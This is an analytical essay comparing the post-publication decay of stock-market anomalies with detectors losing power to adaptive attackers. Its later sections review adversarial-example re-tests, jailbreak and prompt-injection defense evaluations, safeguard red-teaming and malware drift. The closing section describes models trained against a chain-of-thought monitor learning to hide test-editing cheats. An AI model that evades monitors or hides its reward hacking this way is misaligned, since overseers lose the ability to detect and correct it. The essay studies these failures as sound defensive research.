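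Trading costs and risk make anomalies harder to exploit. Small stocks tend to have wide gaps between the buying and selling price, and short sellers pay a fee to borrow shares. If a stock's price moves a lot for reasons specific to the company, a trader can be right on average and still lose heavily, and betting against the market as a whole doesn't remove that risk. Economists call these obstacles limits to arbitrage.

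McLean and Pontiff scored each anomaly on five measures of the cost of trading or holding its stocks: their size, their trading volume, the gap between buying and selling prices, company-specific risk, and whether they pay dividends. On all five measures, anomalies with higher costs earned more after publication, and the difference was statistically significant for most of them. They had usually earned more before publication too, so the result shows that they kept a higher return, but not necessarily that they lost a smaller share of it.

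More recent figures suggest that they also lost a smaller share. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) calculated the median monthly return of about 200 published anomalies, first using all stocks and then using only those of the roughly 3,000 largest companies.

| Median return, basis points a month | Through 2005 | From 2006 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 48 | 19 | 60% |
| Larger stocks only | 26 | 7 | 73% |

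The anomalies lost more of their return in larger stocks, which are cheaper to trade. But the comparison splits the data by date rather than by publication, so it doesn't show what prompted the trading.

Some economists think that anomalies are a reward for holding riskier stocks rather than pricing mistakes. If so, publication should change returns little, because the risk remains after investors read about it. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann read the original papers and found that they gave a risk explanation for 34 of 173 predictors. Those 34 lost about 66% of their return after the original sample period, compared with 43% for the rest. The difference between the groups could be chance, but the returns of the risk-based predictors clearly did not hold steady. Either peer reviewers had accepted some mispricing as risk, or the risks changed.

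### Signals that no journal published

Signals that no journal had published decayed about as much as published ones, which is evidence against the idea that journal readers caused the decay. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues combined about 240 items from company accounts into 29,000 ratios, with no theory about which ones should matter. For each of the 173 published predictors, they selected the ratios with a *t*-statistic above 2 (an average return more than twice its standard error) in the predictor's sample period, using the same weighting of stocks. This left about 6,000 ratios per predictor. After the sample period ended, the published predictors kept about 52% of their original return and the selected ratios about 50%.

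In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, which can't contain any information about future returns. The ones that had looked good in the original samples earned about zero afterwards. Selection bias alone would have left the accounting ratios with nothing too, but they kept half of their original returns. This makes it hard to believe that the published anomalies were also a product of data mining and that the half they lost was never real.

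The timing of the loss is also evidence against selection bias. For the 20 kinds of ratio with the strongest record in 1963–1980, the average return did not fall from 1981 to 2004, as it should have if selection bias had inflated the first estimate. After 2004 they typically earned only 20% to 50% of their original return. A change in the market in the early 2000s affected published and unpublished signals alike.

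Publication could still explain the decay if traders who followed the journals also traded the unpublished ratios without knowing it. The themes do overlap, since the best ratios from before 1980 measure investment, share and debt issuance, and accruals (profit that a company hasn't yet received in cash), all of which journals covered later. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped every mined ratio whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with those of the matching published predictor, and the rest decayed about as much. In another check, they set apart ratios that resembled any predictor already in the literature. If publication caused the decay, the remaining ratios should have done better than the published predictors, but they generally did slightly worse. This check doesn't cover predictors that entered the literature later, so some spillover from publication remains possible.

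The same data give a smaller publication effect than McLean and Pontiff's. Predictors without a risk explanation lost on average 31% of their original return when the sample ended and another 15% of it at publication. The standard error on the second figure is 12 percentage points, so the loss at publication could easily be zero. In a separate regression that allows for a general drop after 2004, that drop is 57 points and the loss at the end of the sample shrinks to 3 points.

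These causes are hard to separate because they overlap in time. The samples ended, on average, in early 2000, and many of the studies came out while trading was becoming electronic. Chen and colleagues split each predictor's record in three ways, and all three splits fit about equally well.

| Where the record is split | Average date | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the original sample | February 2000 | 72 | 37 |
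| Spread of high-speed internet | December 2004 | 71 | 31 |
| Date that best fits the data | March 2001 | 80 | 25 |

The returns are in basis points a month. The third split shows the largest fall partly because the method searches each record for its sharpest break.

Comparing anomalies doesn't settle whether overfitting or arbitrage explains the decline either. Among 60 published strategies, the year of publication alone accounts for 30% of the variation in how far the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) fell, with the fall about 5 percentage points larger for each later year. Signs of overfitting, such as a signal that takes many steps to compute or a return that depends on a handful of stocks, account for another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy explain almost none of the remaining variation. This favors overfitting over arbitrage, but publication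 year, the strongest variable, fits both explanations because in later years researchers may have searched harder for results and traders may have acted faster on what they read.

### Cheaper trading

The most specific alternative to publication as an explanation for the decay is decimalization, the switch by US exchanges in 2001 from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents. This narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made trading cheaper. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What Drives Anomaly Decay?*, attribute 61% of the decay in about 200 anomalies to decimalization, 11% to publication and 28% to general changes in the market.

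These percentages depend heavily on the starting point. Brogaard and colleagues measure the decline in anomaly returns from a peak of about 1.6% a month in 2000 to a later level of 0.3%. Their publication effect of 14 basis points is 11% of that 130-basis-point decline. The same effect is 23% of the average return in the original samples (about 60 basis points), a share that isn't far from McLean and Pontiff's estimate.

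The decimalization estimate is also weaker than it looks. The regression includes a separate effect for each calendar year, and every anomaly went through decimalization at the same time, so the year effects absorb any difference between 2000 and 2002. The effect of decimalization can be estimated only by comparing the months of 2001 before and after the switch in April, and a few months of noisy returns are weak evidence for an effect of 80 basis points.

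Cheaper trading and informed trading can work together to shrink anomalies. Chordia, Subrahmanyam and Tong found in *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity* (2014) that returns on a strategy based on prominent anomalies roughly halved after decimalization. They linked the decline to growth in hedge fund assets, short selling and overall trading. On this account, lower costs mattered because they let traders act on signals, some of which they had read about in journals. If the decline required both publication and liquidity, a statistical method can't meaningfully divide the credit between them.

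Evidence from other countries complicates both explanations. Auer and Rottmann extended the work on liquidity to markets worldwide. According to their abstract, which appears in Quantpedia's *Does High Market Liquidity Cause Vanishing Equity Anomaly Returns?*, rising liquidity mostly came without robust declines in anomaly returns, both in the United States and in most other markets. Jacobs and Müller studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Finance journals are available worldwide, so publication alone is evidently not enough to shrink returns. A decline may also require a large pool of money ready to trade on the result and a market where trading is cheap.

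Researchers' attention to an anomaly could explain its decline better than the date of the first paper does. In *Efficient Scholars*, Shanaev and Ghimire measured attention to ten prominent anomalies by counting articles and citations on Google Scholar. They found that attention explained the decline better than anything else they tested, including a time trend and institutional trading. But McLean and Pontiff had found that citation counts added little in their much larger set of anomalies once they controlled for publication date. Shanaev and Ghimire's sample is also small, and the literature on any well-known anomaly grew over the same decades in which trading became cheaper, which could also explain the decline.

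### Prices that react within days

Monthly returns can show that an anomaly shrank, but not how. In *Publication Effect*, Ivković and Zekhnini (2026) instead studied the days when the information behind an anomaly became public. They used 34 of McLean and Pontiff's anomalies, all based on company accounts, and found the exact date each set of accounts came out. They compared the returns of stocks with high and low values of each anomaly's signal over the three days around that date.

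Before an anomaly was published, the high-signal stocks beat the low-signal ones by 19 basis points in those three days and kept drifting ahead for months. After publication, the three-day gap was about 67 basis points, and hardly any drift followed. The conventional monthly return on the same anomalies fell from 53 to 19 basis points. The conventional portfolio misses the early jump because researchers build in a delay to be sure investors had the data. If a company releases its accounts in March, the portfolio typically doesn't trade on them until the end of June.

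Data mining would not produce this pattern. The original studies did not use the three-day returns, so nobody could have selected an anomaly for doing well on them. If the anomalies had been flukes, the stocks would have shown no consistent reaction on the release dates, before or after publication. If the anomalies had been real but exaggerated by selection bias, later estimates would have been smaller, but the three-day reaction more than tripled. When Ivković and Zekhnini repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen dates near the real ones, the effect disappeared.

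They propose that investors learned from publication which of the many numbers in a company's accounts were worth reading. If so, the reaction should depend on how each signal relates to future profits, and it does. Some signals predicted earnings above expectations, and others predicted earnings below them. Publication raised the three-day reaction by 182 basis points for the group of signals with the most positive link to later earnings and lowered it by 84 basis points for the group with the most negative link. Across the 34 anomalies, the correlation between the change in reaction and the link to later earnings was 0.8. The signals predicted earnings about as well after publication as before.

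Trading costs made little difference here. The publication effect varied by less than 20 basis points between the stocks that were easiest and hardest to sell short, compared with 266 basis points between the two groups of signals. This does not necessarily contradict McLean and Pontiff, because the two studies measure different things. Trading costs may do little to delay traders' first reaction to news but still stop them from removing the last of a mispricing.

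Ivković and Zekhnini's result makes it hard to dismiss the anomalies as flukes, but it is weaker evidence that publication caused the change. Their main regression compares observations before and after publication without controlling for the calendar year, and electronic filing and automated trading would have sped up reactions to company accounts between 1994 and 2022 anyway. They reply that publication dates are scattered over the period, so no single reform can explain the pattern. But a gradual speeding-up could explain part of it, because observations after publication are later on average. It would also produce larger reactions to the signals most informative about earnings. A stricter test would compare published and unpublished signals in the same year.

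### What traders can still earn

The 42 points that survive publication could remain because traders missed part of the signal or because exploiting the rest costs more than it earns. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov estimate that after 2005 an investor could expect about 4 basis points a month from the average anomaly, net of trading costs. This estimate excludes share-borrowing fees, which average 10 to 20 basis points a month and would probably wipe out the profit. Earning the 4 basis points also requires methods that keep trading costs low. Chen and Welch find that portfolios built as in the original studies have an average net return of about −1 basis point.

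Traders appear to have stopped exploiting the anomalies at about the point where further trading no longer pays, as the theory of strategic classification would predict. A signal can therefore survive adaptation because the remaining mispricing is too expensive to remove, which has little to do with the signal's quality.

An investor could expect to gain little by picking the strongest surviving anomalies, at least among larger stocks after 2005. Chen and Welch tested this with a version of the selection-bias correction described earlier. If no anomaly had a real return, the *t*-statistics of 200 anomalies would have a variance of about 1 by chance. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8% of it reflects real differences between anomalies. The best performer earned 66 basis points a month, but its expected return after the correction is about 6 basis points.

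Gonçalves and colleagues point out that investors also can't know in advance how best to split their money between an anomaly and an ordinary market fund. Standard studies calculate an anomaly's alpha, its return beyond what its exposure to the market explains, as if the investor had chosen the best split with hindsight. Calculated this way, the average alpha of 177 anomalies after publication is clearly positive, with a *t*-statistic of 9.43. When Gonçalves and colleagues set the split using only data from before publication, the average alpha was close to zero, with a *t*-statistic of 0.38, and almost half of the anomalies had a negative alpha.

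The reason is that the best mix changed. For the median anomaly, the ideal share of the portfolio was 62% before publication and 36% afterwards, and the anomalies with a large ideal share before publication often did not have one later. A developer who sets a monitor's threshold using old transcripts faces a similar problem, because a signal can keep some of its power even when the old threshold is no longer right. The result applies to investors who add a single anomaly to a market fund, since combining many anomalies and trading each one cautiously can still be profitable before costs.

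### How much of the fall is adaptation

Strictly defined, adaptation is the part of an anomaly's decay that would not have happened without publication. Researchers usually estimate it as the extra fall in the return at publication, on top of the fall that came before. The table sets the original return at 100.

| Estimate | Extra fall at publication | Total fall after publication | Extra fall as a share of the total |
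|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and Pontiff, main result | 32 | 58 | 55% |
| McLean and Pontiff, each month compared with the average anomaly | 23 | 53 | 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, predictors without a risk explanation | 15 | 46 | 32% |

The estimate in the middle row excludes anything that affected all anomalies in the same month, such as cheaper trading. It may exclude too much, because if funds read the literature as a whole and began to trade dozens of anomalies at once, part of their response is counted as a general trend. The 32 points in the main result, however, probably include some of the effect of cheaper trading, because trading became cheaper in the same years that many of the studies appeared.

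A reasonable central estimate is that publication caused a third to a half of the decay, or about 15 to 30 of the original 100 points, but the uncertainty is much wider. Chen and colleagues' estimate is compatible with no publication effect, and at the upper end of McLean and Pontiff's interval, publication would account for all of the decay.

Adaptation explains more of the decay if it includes trading that publication didn't prompt. Traders can find a signal without reading about it, as the decay of the unpublished ratios suggests, and their trading also weakens it. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* attributes only about 10% of the original return to selection bias. If that is right, about 48 of the 58 lost points reflect real changes in the market. Much of that is probably trading against the mispricing, whether journals, private research or lower costs prompted it. Adaptation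 in this broad sense could therefore account for as much as four-fifths of the decay.

An anomaly's return measures the mispricing itself, so neither share can be used to forecast how much power detectors of AI misbehavior will lose. When traders buy the underpriced stocks, the return falls because less mispricing remains. In Ivković and Zekhnini's data, the accounting signals kept predicting earnings while the slow drift in prices disappeared. The equivalent for an AI system would be a monitor that raises fewer flags because the model misbehaves less, which is what a developer wants. The number of flags would also fall if the model hid its misbehavior, but stock returns contain no example of such obfuscation.

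## The record of adversarial machine learning

Adversarial machine learning resembles obfuscation much more than stock trading does, because attackers try to keep the harmful input and remove only the sign that reveals it. Researchers in this field have been breaking one another's defenses for more than a decade, and they publish how much each defense's performance dropped.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

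The field grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, although a classifier now gives it the wrong label. If *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one and *f* the classifier, then

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x*′) ≠ the correct label,

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the test allows. A common limit lets each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8.

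Some defenses try to label altered images correctly, and researchers score them by their accuracy under attack. Others try to detect and reject altered images, so the detection rate and false-alarm rate apply to them directly.

Either score depends on how the attacker prepared. A fixed test uses attacks from an existing collection or a standard method, without tailoring them to the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker is restricted only by the threat model, the defenders' statement of what an attacker may know and change, including limits such as ε.

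An attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once, so the attack success rate can be high even when the detector catches most attempts. If a detector catches 99% of attempts and its errors are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an attacker with 800 attempts is nearly certain to get through.

### Who adapts

In these studies an outside attacker usually does the adapting, so the results apply only partly to models that hide their own misbehavior. An attacker has a deliberate goal, can often see whether an attempt worked, and loses little when one fails. A deployed model usually gets no feedback from its monitor, and someone may stop its job after a single flag. Attack success rates therefore probably overstate how well a model could evade a monitor if it knew only that the monitor existed.

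Training a model against a detector more closely resembles an adaptive attack, because the training algorithm, like an automated attacker, keeps whatever scores well. Training can also go further, because it changes the model itself, while most attackers can change only the input. The results of adaptive attacks are therefore a reasonable warning of the evasions that training could find, though they don't show how quickly it would find them.

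### Image defenses, 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, using attackers who were unaware of the detector and attackers who knew everything about it. Comparing the two shows how much of each loss in detection came from adaptation. The detection rates for three of the detectors were as follows.

| Evidence the detector used | Simple attack, unaware | Stronger attack, unaware | Attack designed for the detector |
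|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 0% |
| The classifier's inner layers | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | evaded |
| Disagreement between randomized runs | 96%, with under 1% false alarms | 75% | 60% on the first try, then evaded |

The first detector kept almost all of its power to detect attacks until the attacker took it into account, which eliminated that power entirely. Evading the detector required altering the image only about 10% more, on average, than attacking an undefended classifier. In terms of strategic classification, the detector relied on a signal that was very easy for attackers to change.

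The second detector read the classifier's activations, much as a probe does. It lost a good part of its power even against the stronger attack that was not adapted to it, where its g-mean² was 0.81 × 0.72 = 0.58. The original test had therefore used attacks that were too easy to detect.

Keeping their parameters secret did little to protect these two detectors. Attackers who knew only what kind of detector they faced trained their own version and developed attacks against it. Those attacks also worked against the first detector 98% of the time and against the second 84% to 98% of the time.

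Another of the ten detectors relied on a peculiarity of the data its designers used rather than on a general property of adversarial examples. It worked on a standard collection of handwritten digits because the pixels at the edge of those images are almost always black, and attacks tended to change them. On small color photographs, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and natural images, so the detector failed there even though no attacker had adapted to it.

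Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use. Against attackers fully informed about the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted in 2018. They broke six completely and one partly. One defense had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack, which they reproduced with the original attack, but their own attack reduced it to 30%. Another defense's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. They had left out two defenses with mathematical proofs of security, so their result is only weak evidence about what provable methods can achieve.

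By 2020, designers tested nearly all their new defenses against adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To check whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defenses from three major conferences and broke all of them.

| Defense | Measure | Original claim | Re-test |
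|---|---|---|---|
| A network with modified activations, trained on attacks | accuracy under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| A detector that checks how stable a label is when noise is added | detection rate | 71.4% | 0% |
| Several networks that vote through an error-correcting code | accuracy under attack | 57% | under 5% |

The detector in the middle row ended up with a detection rate below its false-alarm rate, meaning it flagged altered images less often than natural ones. Its designers had also offered a more elaborate version with ten sources of noise instead of one. In the first round of the re-test, this version caught only 10% of attacks, compared with 17% for the simple one, apparently because it needed more lenient thresholds to keep false alarms down.

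Combining several detectors hadn't helped much in earlier tests either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), researchers attacked combinations of weak defenses and found them not significantly harder to beat than their individual parts. This may be because the parts had similar weaknesses, since the same altered images often fooled several of them.

Researchers who break defenses have a reason to pick weak ones, which could make defenses in general look weaker than they are. This seems to have been a minor problem in the 2018 and 2020 studies. Athalye and colleagues took every defense at the conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses before attacking them and reported every result. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

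### Twelve defenses for language models

Language models face two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defenses against these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against one, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that their detector missed almost no attacks, but the re-test evaded it every time.

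Nasr and colleagues themselves also ran a fixed attack on seven of the defenses, which gives a cleaner comparison than figures from different papers. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the model still completed.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
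|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (detector) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Adaptive attacks also succeeded far more often against the model without any defense (first row), so the rise in a defended row doesn't by itself measure how much power the detector lost. A better measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the detector stopped. MELON's share fell from 100% of fixed attacks to 11% of adaptive ones, and PIGuard's fell from 100% to 29%. PromptGuard and Model Armor had stopped few of the fixed attacks, so they had little power to lose. With about 80 test cases per row,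 differences of a few points may be due to chance.

PIGuard kept the remaining 29%, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep even the 29% if someone lowered its false-alarm rate to a practical level.

The adaptive attacker was a program that could make up to 800 attempts per case. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both groups attacked, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

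Success per attempt was much lower. Without a defense, 11.1% of the submissions against the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked, and with MELON only 0.4% did. So a detector may stop most individual attempts even if almost every determined group of attackers can eventually beat it. But these per-attempt rates are unreliable. In the PromptGuard contest, the rate was higher with the detector than without it for five of the six models. A detector has no obvious way of helping attackers, so it is more likely that different people took part or that they tried harder.

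### Decay, or first tests that were too weak

These studies don't show detectors losing power over time. The re-tests used the same defenses, often with the original designers' code and trained models. When Athalye and colleagues repeated the original attack on the defense with the 80% claim, they got the original result. The better attack would already have worked on the day the defense came out.

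Selection bias doesn't explain most of the falls in performance either, since the first detector Carlini and Wagner tested still caught 98.5% of attacks that ignored it, on images it had not seen. Most of the original tests accurately measured how well a defense worked, but only against attackers who didn't take it into account.

Tramèr and colleagues call the problem methodological. Their attacks used only well-known tools, so the designers of the thirteen defenses could have found the weaknesses themselves. Many had reused an attack built for an earlier defense or stopped the attack after too few steps. Such weak tests can be misleading. The third detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from their first adaptive attack, and a researcher who stopped there would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

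Attacks on a defense can succeed more often because the attack method is better or because the attacker knows how the defense works, and results for the defense MELON roughly separate the two effects. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, a fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. An automated search without information about how MELON worked raised this to 76%, and full knowledge of the defense raised it to 95%. About three-quarters of the increase came from the automated search and a quarter from knowing the design. However, the search used the defended system's responses, so it may have adapted to MELON even without information about its design.

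The losses under adaptive attack count as adaptation, but they don't follow a schedule, unlike post-publication decay, which roughly does. The defenses lacked power against such attackers from the start, and researchers only measured this later. A monitor's high detection rate on transcripts from AI models that never had a reason to avoid detection is therefore very weak evidence of how well it would catch misbehavior by models that do.

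### Defenses that kept their measured power

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study survived. The stronger was adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on small color photographs, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. The other, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% accuracy against attacks limited to smaller changes, close to the 16% its designers had reported.

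This protection is partial, since a standard network labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly, and it applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. But the estimate held up because the designers had already tested against strong attacks.

Adversarial training seems to work only if the attacks used in training are strong. Nasr and colleagues broke three language-model defenses that had been trained against examples of earlier attacks, and their attack on one of them succeeded in every test. In the image studies, several defenses that combined adversarial training with another technique did worse than adversarial training alone. One of these was the defense with the 80% claim, which scored 30% under the better attack, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained it against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack.

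Some defenses don't rely on detection. In one such design, an agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left this design out of their tests because the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. The design suits only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

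Image benchmarks provide a different kind of counterexample. For almost a decade, researchers had compared classifiers on the same test images and kept the methods that scored best, a selection bias that could have made the scores meaningless. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

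Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder, and that reuse of the old ones had done little damage. If years of selection had inflated the scores through overfitting, the newest and best models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more.

The comparison with adversarial tests suggests that frequent use alone does not ruin a test. Choosing among finished models applies little pressure, and a better classifier does label more images correctly, so the researchers were selecting for what they wanted. Selecting models that pass a misbehavior detector does not ensure better behavior if a model can pass by hiding its misbehavior.

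### Safeguards on released models

Most of the studies so far tested research defenses that nobody maintained. Companies keep improving the safeguards on their products, and some have become much harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning a single attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests in that field. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

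Each figure comes from one system, so the factor of 40 isn't a general rate of progress. AISI also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, describes one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The developer had evidently strengthened the safeguards where it thought they mattered most.

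The improvement seems to come from work on safeguards rather than from more capable models. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the monitor is weaker than the model, for example when the attacker and the model converse in a language the monitor can't read.

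The best count of attack attempts comes from tests of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to attack successive versions of the classifiers and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions. The last row of the table adds the result for the final system described earlier.

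| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The counts are so small that no single step in the table is clearly an improvement. If the second system had been as easy to break as the first, we would expect the testers to have found about four vulnerabilities, and finding two or fewer would not have been unusual. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally strong, a split at least this favorable to the newer ones would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The organizers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds, which makes the rates harder to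 compare.

Results for the two-stage system depended heavily on who attacked it. No participant in the paid program found a single attack that got answers to all eight questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Evading the classifiers can also leave the attacker with a much less useful assistant. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions while it followed the unusual formats of two evasion techniques. Its accuracy was 74% normally, 49% with one technique and 32% with the other. The gap between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

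Results from 2026 are just as uneven. In February, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. In May, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This time can't be added to the earlier comparison, because hacking and biology have different safeguards.

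In July, the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. The leaderboard uses a representative sample of jailbreaks, so it is closer to a fixed test than to an adaptive one. Failing it is strong evidence of weakness, but passing it doesn't show how a model would fare against someone who studied its particular safeguards.

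Overall, the effort needed to break the best safeguards has risen even though attackers adapt. But these figures compare old defenses with new ones rather than tracking one unchanged detector over time. Between the two, developers found and fixed weaknesses and added layers.

### Malware detectors over time

Researchers can measure how a detector performs without updates by training it on files from one period and testing it on files from later ones. Malware researchers do this routinely because their archives record when each program appeared.

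*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) re-tested three Android malware classifiers on 129,000 apps from a three-year period. Published classifiers had F1 scores of up to 0.99, which suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but two errors were common in the studies behind such scores. Some studies had trained on apps newer than the test apps, so the classifier had learned from malware that didn't exist yet when it was supposedly in use. Some had also used an unrealistic share of malware, which distorts F1. With both errors corrected, the tests confirmed that earlier scores had been too high and showed that performance declined as the test apps got newer.

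A detector's performance can decay quickly. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Yizheng Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a classifier on one year of apps. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of new data.

Chen and colleagues attribute that fall to changes in both malware and harmless apps. The developers of harmless apps have no reason to hide from a malware detector, but as they adopt new software libraries and phone features, their apps stop resembling the training data. Malware authors do the same and also switch to new kinds of fraud. Researchers call such changes *concept drift*. Some of the lost detections surely do come from deliberate evasion, by malware authors who test their programs against detectors before releasing them, but an overall score can't show how many.

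Comparing harmless apps with malware would help to separate drift from evasion. Drift should affect harmless apps as well, so false alarms would tend to rise while detections fall. Evasion should affect only malware, changing the features that the detector relies on most while leaving the program's harmful function intact. AI developers could make the same comparison when they replace a model. If a monitor's scores shift as much on harmless transcripts as on bad ones, the new model probably just writes differently, and the monitor needs newer training data. A shift only on bad transcripts would be more worrying because it could indicate evasion.

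## Experiments that train models against a detector

Researchers who train a language model against a detector control the reward and can check which attempts were really cheating. They can therefore better judge how much of a detector's decline comes from deliberate evasion, which nobody can say exactly for malware detectors.

### Why flags alone are not enough

Most of these experiments share a design. A model practices tasks on which it can earn reward by cheating, and a detector's verdict lowers the reward:

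reward = task reward − λ × verdict.

The verdict is 1 if the detector flags the attempt and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Throughout training, the researchers track how often the model cheats and what fraction of the cheating the detector flags. To count the cheating, they need evidence that the detector doesn't use, such as a hidden test that only an honest solution passes.

The invented figures below show the problem for a developer who sees only the flags. In each row the model makes 1,000 attempts, and the detector raises no false alarms.

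| | Cheating attempts | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| After training: honesty | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| After training: obfuscation | 600 | 20 | 3% |
| After training: some of each | 200 | 20 | 10% |

All three trained models produce about 20 flags, so only the count of actual cheating tells them apart.

The outcome depends partly on whether honest work pays. Suppose cheating always earns a task reward of 1, an honest attempt earns it with probability *h*, and the detector flags a cheating attempt with probability *d*. Cheating then earns more on average if

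1 − λ*d* > *h*.

With λ = 1 and an honest success rate *h* of 30%, cheating earns more reward than honest work once the model can bring its detection rate *d* below 70%. Training can also raise *h* by making the model better at the honest task. But some experiments use tasks that are impossible without cheating, so *h* is zero and the model can increase its reward only by lowering *d*.

### Early honesty, later obfuscation

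The best-known experiment comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks in which it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted an attempt as cheating if all tests passed but at least one failed after they restored the original tests. They used GPT-4o as the monitor and gave it only the chain of thought.

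Without a penalty, the model cheated increasingly often, and the monitor's detection rate approached 100% about halfway through training. The rate rose because the model became more open about its plans, not because the monitor improved. When the model lost its reward for being flagged, the detection rate fell to nearly zero. The penalized model also solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the unpenalized one, but it still cheated at a significant rate, so it belongs in the last row of the table.

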